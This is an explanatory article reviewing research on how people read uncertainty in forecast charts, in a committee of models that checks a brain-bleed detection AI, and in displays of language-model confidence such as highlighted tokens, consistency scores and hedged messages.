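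| Instructions | Extra damage predicted when a track crossed the rig | Knew that a crossing does not make a hit more likely |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.70 points | 35% |
| General video | 0.96 points | 42% |
| Specific video | 0.66 points | 90% |

The specific video reduced the effect by about 60%. Nine in ten people who watched it could state the rule afterwards, yet the group still rated the damage 0.66 points higher when a track crossed the rig. Too few people answered wrongly to explain a difference that large, so some people must have known the rule without fully applying it.

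Explaining the cone has had a similar result. Padilla cites experiments by Boone, Gunalp and Hegarty in which instructions reduced misconceptions about the cone but did not consistently change people's judgements about the storm. A designer who tests an explanation only by asking people whether they understood it could therefore overestimate how much it helps.

### How many COVID-19 forecasts to show

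During the pandemic, the COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected predictions from more than 50 research groups. *Impact of COVID-19 forecast visualizations on pandemic risk perceptions* (2022) tested 34 displays of the same death data with 2,549 participants. Charts showing all 35 available models, or six chosen by an expert, were among those that most consistently made people feel at greater risk.

In *Multiple Forecast Visualizations (MFVs)*, Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues (2022) examined how many models such a chart should include. In November 2021, they showed 200 US residents 16 charts of predicted COVID-19 deaths in the country. Fourteen of the charts had between 2 and 15 lines, each from a different research group. Another showed only the weighted median of the ten models with the best recent record, and the last added a 95% range around that median. Half of the participants saw the lines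 in colour and half in grey.

Participants rated how trustworthy each chart was from 0 to 100 and said whether deaths would increase, decrease or stay the same over the next two weeks, or that they were unsure. Weekly deaths in fact fell by 32%, from 8,457 to 5,716. The researchers scored "increase" as 1, "stay the same" as 0 and "decrease" as −1, and left out the unsure answers. The table compares some of the charts with the 95% range.

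| Chart | Trust (points out of 100) | Movement of the average prediction towards "decrease" |
|---|---|---|
| Median only | −10.5 | 0.00 |
| 2 models | −35.9 | 0.12 |
| 4 models | −25.3 | −0.05 |
| 5 models | −26.4 | 0.68 |
| 6 models | −22.4 | 0.19 |
| 9 models | −19.5 | 0.54 |
| 15 models | −18.6 | 0.49 |

People trusted the 95% range most and the median second, but these were among the charts that led to the worst predictions. Padilla and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between trust and performance. A simple chart looks clear and authoritative, but it leaves out the disagreement among forecasts that might have made readers consider a fall in deaths. Among charts with several models, trust rose with the number of lines up to about nine and then levelled off. The researchers recommend showing roughly six to nine forecasts, because further lines added neither trust nor accuracy.

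Simple charts also made people less likely to say they were unsure. In a second experiment, with 299 people, one group saw forecasts that stayed roughly within the 95% range. In this group, 49 of 99 people were unsure after seeing two models, but only 6 after seeing the median and 5 after seeing the range. The range and the median again led to the worst predictions.

The other two groups saw the same charts with a best-case or worst-case forecast added. When this forecast appeared as a line beside the 95% range, 24 of 100 people who saw the best case and 20 of 100 who saw the worst case were unsure. Predictions were further from the real outcome when the charts included the worst case, but not when they included the best case.

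Designers can use colour to change how much people trust a chart without changing how well they predict from it. Grey charts got an average trust rating of 49.8 and coloured ones 45.0 (p = .031), but people's predictions were no better with one than with the other.

### How strong the evidence for the trade-off is

Both experiments tested predictions about the same two weeks, in which deaths happened to fall. Any chart that made people lean towards "decrease" therefore led to accurate predictions, even if people had misread it. This could also be why the worst-case line made predictions worse. If deaths had risen, that line might have improved them. People who followed the median may have read it correctly and been wrong because the forecast was wrong.

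In the first experiment, the average prediction was much closer to the right answer with five forecast lines on the chart than with four, but with six it moved most of the way back. This also suggests that the number of lines was not all that mattered, and the particular forecasts shown probably caused the shifts. Padilla and colleagues acknowledge the irregularities and call for experiments that control the data.

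In their third experiment, 800 people saw an identical band with different labels. Average trust was 51 when the label called it a 25% range, 53 for a 50% range, 70 for 95% and 67 for 99%. The researchers worry that people put so much trust in a 25% range. But a 25% range can be well calibrated, so trust in the forecast need not match the label. A lower label does mean that the forecast rules out less. If the distribution is bell-shaped, labelling the band 25% instead of 95% makes the implied spread about six times as wide. We can't tell from the trust ratings whether participants understood this.

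*Striking a Balance* (2024) reports a broader test using COVID-19 forecasts from five dates between 2020 and 2022. Forecasts from only some of these dates matched what happened next. The researchers told participants only that the charts showed deaths from "a type of disease", so that memories of the pandemic would not affect their answers. The two experiments, with 695 and 389 participants, compared charts showing anything from all the forecasts to a single summary range.

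Readers who saw a chart with eight representative forecasts made the best predictions and were also less surprised by the real outcome. Readers may place more trust in charts that summarise the forecasts more heavily. These findings support the trade-off on more than one measure, and eight lines is within the range that Padilla and colleagues recommend. However, the researchers added the eight-line chart to the first experiment seven weeks after the other groups had taken part, so differences between the groups may explain some of its advantage in that experiment.

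### Lines as objects and bunching as certainty

People misread both cones and tracks by treating a mark on the chart as something physical. They take the edge of the cone for the edge of the storm, and a sampled track for a route. Padilla suggests that navigation apps may encourage the second error, because each line in an app is a road the driver could take. People also bring habits from other charts. In an experiment by Joslyn and LeClerc, people mistook the ends of an uncertainty range for the day's high and low temperatures, even though a key explained the range.

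Even two lines can cause this problem. Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 500 people each, reported in *Examining Interpretation Strategies for Multiple Forecast Visualizations with Two and Four Forecasts*. Many participants tried to average the forecasts by eye. Others picked one forecast and ignored the rest, and some relied on incidental features of the drawing, such as the point where two lines crossed or the cap at the end of a bar.

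With more lines, readers also look at how closely the lines bunch together. In the first two experiments by Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues, about a fifth of participants said they had based their trust on how much the forecasts agreed. Sarma, Hedayati and Kay (2025), in *More Forecasts, More (Decision) Problems*, found that people decided cautiously when forecasts were evenly spread, giving more weight to the worst case than to the best. When most forecasts clustered near one end, people sometimes discounted the one that stood apart.

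Ignoring an outlier is sensible if the other forecasts are independent and the outlier comes from a poor model. But how closely forecasts agree also depends on which models the designer chose and what those models share. Suppose a chart shows ten forecasts, seven predicting a fall in deaths and three a rise. If five of the seven come from versions of one group's model, with the same data and assumptions, the chart contains only three separate forecasts of a fall, the same as the number predicting a rise.

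Models from different groups can also agree because they share an assumption. COVID-19 forecasts differed partly because modellers made different assumptions about mask and vaccine rules. If most modellers assume that the rules will stay in place, their forecast lines will bunch together, and those forecasts may all be wrong if the government lifts the rules.

Removing similar lines creates a different problem, because it hides how many models agree. To choose its eight forecasts, *Striking a Balance* grouped the available ones by their predictions for the final week and took one from each group. This reduces clutter and keeps outliers visible, but a group of twenty forecasts and a lone outlier each get one line. Readers who treat bunching as a sign of certainty would then underestimate that agreement. A designer could avoid this by labelling each line with the number of forecasts it represents,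 although the label would not show how many of them are independent.

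## Brain scans: a committee of models that checks another model

Readers of a forecast chart judge for themselves how far the lines agree. A computer can also measure that agreement and turn it into advice. Researchers at Stanford University built a system that does this, the Ensembled Monitoring Model, for an AI tool that looks for bleeding in the brain. They described it in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025), released as a preprint in May 2025 and published in the journal *npj Digital Medicine* that October.

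The tool, a commercial product cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, reports whether a head scan shows bleeding and marks suspicious slices, but gives no confidence score. Its maker has not disclosed its design or training data. A hospital therefore can't calculate a confidence score from the tool's internal workings, but it can run other models on the same scan and compare their results with the tool's.

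### How the committee works

1. The tool reads the scan and answers "bleeding" or "no bleeding".
2. Five other neural networks read the same scan, and each gives its own yes/no answer.
3. Software counts how many of the five agree with the tool.
4. The count becomes one of three signals, which tell the radiologist to have more, similar or less confidence in the tool's answer than usual.

| Models that agree with the tool | Signal if the tool answers "bleeding" | Signal if the tool answers "no bleeding" |
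|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | Increased | Increased |
| 3 or 4 | Similar | Similar |
| 1 or 2 | Decreased | Similar |
| None | Decreased | Decreased |

When the signal is "decreased", the radiologist should ignore the tool's answer and read the scan as usual. The thresholds are stricter for "no bleeding" answers, where the signal stays "similar" even if four of the five models detect bleeding. Fang's team chose the thresholds with advice from radiologists, after looking at how often the tool was right at each level of agreement. When they tried a looser rule for "no bleeding" answers, it led to more unnecessary reviews.

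The five networks have different designs, but all were trained on the same 18,370 scans from a public competition in 2019. About 41% of those scans showed bleeding.

### How well the signal sorts scans

The researchers tested the system on 2,919 scans from their own hospital, 1,315 of which showed bleeding.

| Tool's answer | All five models agree | At least one disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| "Bleeding", right | 632 | 151 |
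| "Bleeding", wrong | 21 | 39 |
| "No bleeding", right | 847 | 697 |
| "No bleeding", wrong | 117 | 415 |

The tool was wrong in 9% of the scans on which all five models agreed with it and in 35% of the others. All five typically agreed with it when the bleeding was obvious or the brain was clearly normal. The models disagreed more often when the bleeding was slight, or when something else, such as a tumour or a calcium deposit, looked like blood. The results were similar when the researchers used the five models to check an open-source bleeding detector.

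The signal was less useful for finding the bleeds that the tool had missed. The tool missed 532 bleeds, or 40% of the total. Fang's figures for the gain in accuracy imply that about 100 of these received the "decreased" signal. Another 117 received "increased", and the remaining 315 or so received "similar". A radiologist who rechecked only the scans with the "decreased" signal would have rechecked about one in five of the missed bleeds.

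### Why the meaning depends on how common bleeding is

Bleeding was much more common in the test scans than it is in most wards. How often the same signal is wrong can vary widely with how common bleeding is. The table below applies the tool's and the committee's error rates from the 2,919 scans to three groups of patients.

| Scans that show bleeding | "Bleeding" answers that are wrong | The same, when all five models agree | "No bleeding" answers that are wrong | The same, when all five models agree |
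|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 13% | 6% | 15% | 7% |
| 15% | 26% | 13% | 7% | 3% |
| 5% | 54% | 34% | 2% | 1% |

Where only 5% of scans show bleeding, a "bleeding" answer backed by all five models is still wrong a third of the time. The signal "increased confidence" is accurate, because the tool would be wrong more often without the committee's support. But the signal doesn't show how high the confidence was to begin with, so a radiologist who takes it to mean "almost certainly right" would be badly misled.

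Fang and colleagues weighed the signal's benefit against its false alarms, or reviews of correct answers. For "bleeding" answers, the benefit was larger at all three prevalence levels. At 5% prevalence, reviewing the flagged scans would raise the accuracy of these answers from about 46% to 63%, a relative gain of 38%, while false alarms would affect 0.14% of scans.

For "no bleeding" answers, Fang's team found a net benefit only at 30% prevalence. At 5%, accuracy would rise by 0.41% in relative terms, with false alarms in 1.4% of scans. Per 1,000 scans, the signal would catch about 4 bleeds the tool had missed and prompt about 14 unnecessary reviews. The team don't count this as a net benefit because the false alarm rate is larger than the accuracy gain. A hospital might reasonably disagree, since a missed brain bleed can be fatal and an unnecessary review mostly takes time.

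Hospitals also need to know which level applies to which patients. Fang's team link the 30% level to emergency patients in their results, and Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* describes a net gain at the level typical of emergency departments. But the study's methods section gives the hospital's own figures as 35% for inpatients, 9% for outpatients and 6.5% for emergency patients.

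### The effect on radiologists is an estimate

Radiologists in the study advised on the thresholds, but none made decisions with the signal. To calculate the gains in accuracy, Fang's team "assumed that the radiologists will always correctly label the cases" that received the "decreased" signal, and kept the tool's answer for all the others.

A radiologist looks at every scan and would catch some of the tool's mistakes even without the signal. The signal could also do harm by reassuring radiologists about the 117 bleeds that the tool missed and the signal marked "increased". Suppose that without the signal they would find 80% of the bleeds the tool missed. With it, they would find 95% of the 100 marked "decreased", a gain of 15, but only 60% of the 117 marked "increased", a loss of about 23. They would then miss about 8 more bleeds than without the signal, even though it sorts the scans well.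 These rates are invented, and the study did not measure the real ones.

The Stanford Medicine announcement nevertheless reports that the system increased clinicians' confidence in more than half of the cases. The researchers counted how many scans received the "increased" signal, but did not measure clinicians' confidence. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) similarly states that the study demonstrates a way to reduce radiologists' cognitive burden, which the study did not measure either. A direct test would compare how many bleeds radiologists miss when they read scans with the tool alone and with the tool plus the signal.

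### Separate training does not make errors independent

Agreement is strong evidence only if the models make their mistakes independently. Suppose six models, such as a tool and a committee of five, each answer a yes/no question wrongly in 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, all six are wrong together with probability

$$0.1^6 = 0.000001,$$

or once in a million cases.

Now suppose that 5% of cases fool every model, perhaps because the bleeding is too faint to see. Each model still has an overall error rate of 10%, and its other errors are independent. All six are now wrong together in at least 5% of cases, or 50,000 in a million. They are all right in about 69% of cases, so a unanimous answer is wrong with probability

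$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.69} \approx 7\%.$$

This is only slightly better than the 10% error rate of a single model. With twenty such models, unanimous answers would be wrong 13% of the time, which is worse than one model alone. This is because at least one of the twenty usually makes a mistake on ordinary cases and breaks the unanimity, while the cases that every model gets wrong still produce full agreement.

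This effect was large in the brain scans. The tool and all five models missed the same bleed in 117 of the 1,315 cases. The tool missed 40% of the bleeds. Even if each of the five models had also missed 40%, independent errors would have produced only about 6 such cases.

Some bleeds are hard for any model to detect, and the five models were trained on the same data. Fang's team don't know whether the commercial tool was trained on it too. To reduce shared mistakes, they suggest training the models on artificial scans of difficult cases. They also found that the committee got better at detecting the tool's errors as it grew from one model to four, but that adding a fifth made little further difference on one of their two measures.

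The same count, such as "5 of 5 models agree", may also justify more confidence for one patient than for another. Fang, Cheuy and colleagues report that the system performed unevenly across gender, age and racial groups, probably because some groups were underrepresented in the training data or differed from the patients in it.

### How people react to a second opinion

In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) tested how people use an AI's answer when they also see another opinion. In their first experiment, 428 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. An AI judged the same reviews and was right on 15. One group saw only the AI's answers. The other three groups also saw a second opinion from another worker, who had judged the reviews without seeing the AI's answers. These second opinions agreed with the AI about 77%, 51% or 30%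 of the time, depending on the group.

The second opinions made people follow the AI less, whether it was right or wrong. In the group with the most agreement, over-reliance fell by 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by 6. If the AI is right in a share $p$ of cases, the resulting change in accuracy is

$$12(1-p) - 6p$$

percentage points. With $p = 0.75$, as in the experiment, accuracy falls by 1.5 points, although Lu's team found no statistically significant change. Second opinions with these effects would improve decisions only if the AI were right less than two thirds of the time.

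Lu and colleagues also modelled how people responded to each review. Their results imply the following chances that a typical participant would give the same answer as the AI on a typical review, for the group with the most agreement.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No second opinion | 87% | 79% |
| Second opinion agrees with the AI | 83% | 71% |
| Second opinion disagrees with the AI | 67% | 55% |

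Disagreement made people follow the AI much less, by 20 points when the AI was right and 24 when it was wrong, but agreement did not make them follow it more. If radiologists reacted the same way, the "decreased" signal would affect their decisions but the "increased" signal might not.

People also reacted to disagreement that was almost useless for judging whether the AI was right. The second opinions that agreed least with the AI contradicted it on 69% of the reviews it got right and 73% of those it got wrong. When they contradicted it, the AI was still right 74% of the time, compared with 75% overall. The people shown these opinions followed the AI least, though they would have lost very little by ignoring the disagreements.

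Participants may have relied on these cues because they had not read the reviews closely. Half of them finished the task in under three minutes, or about nine seconds per review, and each review was nearly 300 words long. A radiologist who examines a scan properly has more evidence of their own to weigh against the committee's.

A second experiment, with 516 people, tested whether the source of the second opinion matters. Some participants were told that it came from another worker and others that it came from another AI model, but all the second opinions came from workers. The label made no significant difference to reliance. Two of the four groups with second opinions, including one told that the opinions came from an AI, were significantly less accurate than people who saw only the AI's answers.

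The third experiment had 336 participants in three groups, two of which could request a second opinion. Only 34% of one group and 39% of the other ever did. Among the 31 people who requested opinions from workers who usually agreed with the AI, over-reliance was 47%, compared with 61% among similar people without the option, and under-reliance did not rise significantly. But people chose whether to ask, so other differences between them could explain the result. Across everyone who had the option, under-reliance still rose.

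### When the adviser agrees with you

A radiologist may judge the tool by whether it agrees with their own reading, as well as by whether the five models agree with it. Comparing it with their own reading can work when their mistakes and the tool's are independent. Someone who is right 70% of the time will agree with an adviser who is right 80% of the time in $0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 62\%$ of cases, but with one who is right 60% of the time in only 54%. More agreement then suggests a better adviser, even if nobody reveals the right answers.

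In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2019) tested what happens when agreement and accuracy don't go together. Their 46 participants saw two boxes of dots for a fraction of a second, judged which held more, and rated their confidence. They then heard from one of four advisers and could change their answer. The advisers were simulated people with photographs and recorded voices, not AI systems. Half of the participants heard a tone after each wrong final answer, and the other half received no feedback on individual answers.

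Two advisers were right about 80% of the time and two about 60%. Within each pair, one agreed with the participant's first answer about 80% of the time and the other about 60%. Participants' first answers were right about 70% of the time, so each adviser's agreement was evidence of a different strength.

| Adviser | Agrees when the participant is right | Agrees when the participant is wrong | Chance that the participant is right, if the adviser agrees |
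|---|---|---|---|
| 80% accurate, agrees often | 93% | 50% | 81% |
| 80% accurate, agrees less often | 79% | 17% | 92% |
| 60% accurate, agrees often | 79% | 83% | 69% |
| 60% accurate, agrees less often | 64% | 50% | 75% |

The adviser in the third row shares the participant's mistakes. When this adviser agrees, the participant should become slightly less confident, because the chance of being right falls from 70% to 69%.

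Without feedback, participants gave higher trust ratings to advisers who agreed with them more often (p < .001), while the advisers' accuracy made no significant difference. With feedback, accuracy had the largest effect on trust (p < .001), but agreement still raised it (p = .02).

Even without feedback, people changed their answers and confidence somewhat more in response to the accurate advisers, although their trust ratings did not distinguish these advisers from less accurate ones. Pescetelli and Yeung think people use their own confidence as a substitute for feedback, because an adviser who contradicts an answer they are sure of is probably wrong.

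The researchers examined a weakness of this method in another experiment. They analysed data from 48 people who each worked with three advisers. The advisers were equally accurate and agreed with the participant equally often overall, but one agreed mostly when the participant was already confident. Participants gave this adviser the highest trust ratings when they received no feedback and the lowest when they did. Feedback can therefore correct some misplaced trust, although agreement still raised trust in the earlier experiment.

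Radiologists may not learn for some time, if ever, that they and the tool have both missed a bleed. They are also likely to share some of the committee's mistakes. Fang, Cheuy and colleagues note that the system typically fails on scans that are hard for radiologists too, such as those with very slight bleeding. A radiologist could see nothing on such a scan, learn that the tool and all five models agree, and become more confident in a wrong answer. Participants in the skin cancer experiment also grew more confident when the AI shared their mistake.

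### Does the reason for the uncertainty matter?

A vote count shows that models disagree, but not whether the cause is gaps in what the models have learned (epistemic uncertainty) or variation in the outcome itself (aleatoric uncertainty). A display could also show the cause, and Holstein and colleagues tested whether people use that information in two experiments on house prices, each with 80 people.

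Participants estimated a price, saw a simulated AI's price range and could revise their estimate. The researchers measured reliance by the weight of advice, treating the middle of the range as the AI's estimate. In the first experiment, each person judged 12 houses. The researchers told half the participants that the range reflected "knowledge uncertainty" (epistemic) and the other half that it reflected "data uncertainty" (aleatoric). Everyone had first passed a test on the meaning of their term.

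People relied less on the AI when its range was wider (p < .001), but the stated reason for the uncertainty made no significant difference (p = .95). Reliance seemed to fall faster as epistemic uncertainty grew, but this difference was not significant either (p = .08). Holstein's team present the steeper fall as a finding in their conclusion, which is more than this evidence supports.

In the second experiment, everyone judged 16 apartments with a price range. Half also saw separate ratings for the two kinds of uncertainty, from "very low" to "very high". The average weight of advice was 0.45 with the separate ratings and 0.48 without them, not a significant difference (p = .32). Among people who saw the ratings, both kinds of uncertainty lowered reliance by similar amounts, and the average weight fell from 0.88 when both were very low to 0.18 when both were very high. But the separate ratings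 made people more likely to reject the advice entirely when aleatoric uncertainty was high (p = .026). The result for epistemic uncertainty was similar but not quite significant (p = .053).

The AI's range could also seem to confirm people's first estimates. Participants moved less towards the AI's estimate when their own first estimate fell inside the range. A wider range is more likely to contain that estimate, so a more uncertain AI estimate can seem to confirm what more people already think. Holstein and colleagues warn that this apparent confirmation could lead to over-reliance, though they did not measure whether people's reliance was appropriate.

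The experiments also don't test the main practical use of the distinction, which is to show when a second adviser could help, as in the earlier example of the aunt who sells rural houses. Participants could only keep or change their estimate, but a radiologist who sees the committee disagree could also ask a colleague or order another scan.

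## Language-model answers: highlighted words and conflicting answers

The bleeding detector gives one yes/no answer for each scan. A large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, may answer a question with a paragraph containing ten claims, some right and some wrong. Readers can't tell from a single confidence score for the paragraph which claims to check. Designers have tried two other displays. One colours the uncertain parts of the text, and the other shows whether several answers to the same question agree.

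### What a token's probability measures

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step, it calculates a probability for every possible next token and picks one. The probability of a whole text is the product of these probabilities:

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Here $w_t$ is the token at position $t$. The model has already calculated these numbers, so software can easily colour the improbable tokens. But each number is the probability that a token comes next given the text so far, not the probability that the claim is true.

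A model writing about a woman who plays football might follow "She is a" with "footballer" at a probability of 45%, "football player" at 35%, "midfielder" at 18% and "singer" at 2%. A display that marks improbable words would colour "footballer", although 98% of the probability is on phrases that mean she plays football. If the model then wrote that she was born in Lyon, when she was born in Berlin, the next word, "France", might have a probability of 99% because it fits "Lyon". The display would leave "France" unmarked, although it is wrong.

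In *RELIC*, Cheng, Sachan and colleagues (2023) watched five people check a language model's answers. Four of them looked at the token probabilities. One pointed out that a low probability might only reflect a choice between two wordings, such as "footballer" and "football player".

### Uncertainty for words, reasoning steps and whole answers

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested token highlighting against two less detailed displays. Their 192 participants answered eight difficult yes/no medical questions with the help of a language model, which was right on four of them. Participants could also click links in the model's answer or search the web. The researchers recruited people with a university degree and no medical job, and divided them into four groups of 48. Everyone saw the same answers, but the display of uncertainty differed:

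- **No display**: the answer alone.
- **Token level**: a red background behind each word, darker for less probable words. Participants could hide the colour on words below a chosen level of uncertainty.
- **Relation level**: a diagram that split the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own uncertainty.
- **Whole answer**: a bar showing one uncertainty percentage.

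The token display used the model's probabilities. If a word consisted of several tokens, the software took the geometric mean of their probabilities. For example, a word made of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 would get $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.4} = 0.6$, displayed as 40% uncertainty. For the other two displays, the researchers prompted the model to rate its own uncertainty.

| | No display | Token level | Relation level | Whole answer |
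|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was right | 83% | 89% | 82% | 77% |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 52% | 57% | 52% | 55% |
| Agreed with the AI overall | 67% | 73% | 67% | 66% |
| Accuracy of final answers | 66% | 65% | 65% | 62% |
| Confidence in own answers (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.16 | 3.96 | 4.09 |

Token-level marking significantly raised agreement with the AI, by about 6 percentage points both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. People accepted more of its answers without getting better at detecting its errors, as with Display A in the example of a hundred cases. The AI was right only half the time, so accepting more of its answers did not improve accuracy, and none of the displays changed accuracy significantly.

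Marking doubtful words made people accept more answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the marks reassured people, possibly because most words in fluent text are highly probable, so a few red words can make the rest look safe. The experiment did not test this explanation. Some participants said the marks helped them decide what to check, while others called them "visual noise".

The relation-level diagram reduced outside checking. People who saw it clicked links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without a display, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. They agreed with the AI no more often, but more often reported basing their answers on it. Villavicencio's team think participants treated the diagram itself as a form of checking.

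This may have done less harm than the totals suggest. People who saw the diagram searched on 34% of the questions the AI got wrong but only 16% of those it got right, so many of the searches they skipped may have been unnecessary. The fall in link clicks is harder to interpret because the paper reports click rates of 12% for right answers and 20% for wrong ones in this group, which can't produce an overall rate of 32%.

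The relation-level and whole-answer displays also made people significantly less confident in their own answers. People in every group were more confident when the AI was right than when it was wrong, and the displays did not significantly change the size of this difference. There is therefore no clear evidence that the displays lowered confidence mainly when people were about to accept a wrong answer, which is when lower confidence would be useful.

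The experiment can't show that the level of detail caused these effects, because the displays also differed in how they calculated and drew the uncertainty. Villavicencio and colleagues argue that each level needs its own method in practice. They also kept the model's own estimates, which can be overconfident, so better estimates might have led to different behaviour. The answers came from GPT-4o-mini, an older model, so the results are better evidence of how people read these displays than of how often current models make mistakes.

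### Marking the parts that people need to change

A display could instead mark the words that a person will probably have to correct. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* with 30 programmers at a large technology company. Each programmer had three short tasks, with up to ten minutes per task, and started from flawed code written by Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI.

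Each programmer did one task without highlights, one with highlights on improbable tokens and one with highlights on tokens that programmers were likely to edit. To find the likely edits, the researchers had asked six other programmers per task to correct the same code, and they highlighted the tokens that at least four of the six had changed. The two kinds of highlighting covered almost the same amount of text, 205 characters for improbable tokens and 203 for likely edits.

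| | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Automated tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Highlighted tokens changed | | 26% | 65% |
| Other tokens changed | 21% | 19% | 13% |
| Usefulness of highlights (1 to 7) | | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Programmers finished significantly faster when the highlights marked tokens likely to be edited than when they marked improbable tokens. The difference in tests passed was not significant (p = .145), although 30 people are too few to rule out a real effect. Highlighting improbable tokens had no measurable benefit over no highlighting.

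For example, the code in one task was supposed to convert a number to base 7, but it added an unnecessary zero to every result. The likely-edit display highlighted only that zero. The other display highlighted correct words, such as "if" and "return", that the model could have replaced with something else.

The comparison gave the likely-edit display an advantage, because its highlights came from people who had already corrected the same code. A real tool would have to predict edits in new code, and Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest training it on records of what programmers change. Even good predictions could leave mistakes unmarked. In the base 7 task, deleting the highlighted zero made the code pass every test, but the code still failed in one unusual case the tests did not cover.

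### Warnings based on a newer model's own uncertainty

A display can also warn people in words. In an experiment with 404 people, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I’m Not Sure, But*, found that hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" reduced agreement with an AI and made people's answers more accurate. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, examined whether newer models give such warnings when they are needed.

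The researchers used a puzzle in which a person describes a piece, and an AI chooses one of the 24 similar pieces it can see and places it. The person cannot see which piece the AI chose. The tokens expressing the AI's choice had an average probability of 97%, but only 53% of the choices were right. When the researchers instead asked the AI to give a probability for each candidate piece, the expected calibration error fell from 44 to 15 percentage points.

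Poelitz and colleagues then showed 210 people recordings of the game and asked them to judge the AI's moves. Each person saw one version of the AI's messages. With the original messages, people accepted 78% of the wrong moves and could not tell right moves from wrong ones. In another version, the messages described the chosen piece precisely, and the researchers added hedges to the messages for moves they knew were wrong. People who saw this version accepted 36% of the wrong moves and still accepted 74% of the right ones.

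A deployed AI has no way to identify which of its moves are wrong, so the researchers also tested hedges placed according to the AI's own uncertainty. People deferred to these hedges too, but their decisions did not improve, because the AI's uncertainty hardly distinguished right moves from wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong move, the AI was more uncertain about the wrong move only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Poelitz's team conclude that such hedges can do more harm than good.

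The researchers also tested what made GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 uncertain. Vague instructions made the models less accurate and, appropriately, more uncertain. But when more of the available pieces looked alike, the error rate rose from 19% to 50% while the models' stated uncertainty barely changed. A warning based on that uncertainty would miss many of these mistakes.

### How repeated answers give a consistency score

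Language models usually choose tokens partly at random, so asking the same question again can produce a different answer. RELIC, the system that Cheng and colleagues built, uses these differences to measure how consistently a model makes each claim:

1. The model answers the same question many times, and RELIC displays one of the answers.
2. The software splits that answer into single claims, such as "Rodrigo is Spanish".
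3. It turns each claim into a question, such as "What is Rodrigo's nationality?"
4. It looks for a reply to that question in each of the other answers.
5. It groups replies that mean the same thing, such as "Spanish" and "from Spain", by checking whether each implies the other.
6. It counts the answers that support the claim, contradict it or don't mention the subject.

The consistency score is the share of answers that support the claim:

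$$c = \frac{\text{answers that support the claim}}{\text{all answers compared}}$$

If 14 of 20 answers say that Rodrigo is Spanish, 4 say he is Portuguese and 2 don't give his nationality, the claim that he is Spanish scores 70%. Unlike a token's probability, this score doesn't fall just because the model can say the same thing in several ways. RELIC shows it as a small bar above each important word, with blue for answers that support the claim, orange for answers that contradict it and empty space for answers that do neither.

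Ten people tried RELIC on a biography of Don Featherstone, who designed the pink plastic flamingo. They differed in how they treated claims that most answers left out. Some deleted these claims, while others kept minor details if no answer contradicted them. One participant kept a claim because it seemed plausible, even though no other answer supported it.

Participants rated RELIC 5.7 out of 7 for ease of use, but only 4.6 for their confidence in using it. Cheng and colleagues conclude that it helps people check generated text, but they did not compare it with an ordinary chatbot or report whether people corrected more errors with it. Their study shows that people could use the display and mostly liked it, but it does not show that they made better decisions about which claims to accept.

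### Why a consistent answer can be wrong

Agreement between answers is weak evidence that they are correct when they tend to contain the same mistakes, as with the committee of models that checks brain scans. A single model can repeat the same mistake in most of its answers to a question.

In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025), Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman asked GPT-4 ten times which of three girls has an elder brother. In the puzzle, Keira and Clarissa have brothers and Olive has a sister. Keira is the oldest child in her family, and the other two are the youngest in theirs. The right answer is Clarissa, but eight of the ten replies began by naming Keira. Someone who counted only these opening statements would have found 80% agreement on an impossible answer.

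Swoopes and colleagues showed 19 participants, nearly all of them graduate students, one answer to a question and sets of ten answers to the same question. They found no significant effect on trust, but with so few participants they could have detected only a large effect. In interviews, some participants said that similar answers made the model seem reliable. One saw varied answers as a sign that the model was knowledgeable, because they contained more facts. Designers who show several answers to convey uncertainty therefore can't assume that everyone will see variety as a warning.

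### Two passages, three passages or ten

*One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024) tested smaller numbers of answers on 252 people. Participants read one, two or three passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Some passages gave the right answer, the United Kingdom, and others argued for Germany with very similar supporting details. Participants then answered three questions about what they had read and rated the AI's abilities.

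When the passages conflicted, people rated the AI as less capable but understood the information better. Both effects were larger with two passages than with three. Lee and colleagues also estimated that, as the AI became more accurate, two passages would improve comprehension more and lower the AI's ratings less. Three passages lowered both comprehension and ratings.

The results suggest that a second answer can make people read more carefully, and that a third may add more work than benefit. But these results come from one question with a pair of carefully matched answers, and the experiment measured comprehension rather than whether people accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones over many questions.

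One person Cheng's team watched said comparing several answers was time-consuming because it meant going back and forth and memorising everything. Another said they would pick only three to read even if ten were available. A summary such as RELIC's saves readers this work, but they then depend on the software to identify correctly which claims mean the same thing.

### Contradictions inside an explanation

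An answer can also conflict with its explanation. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right on half of them. The researchers varied whether Theta explained its answer and whether it linked to sources.

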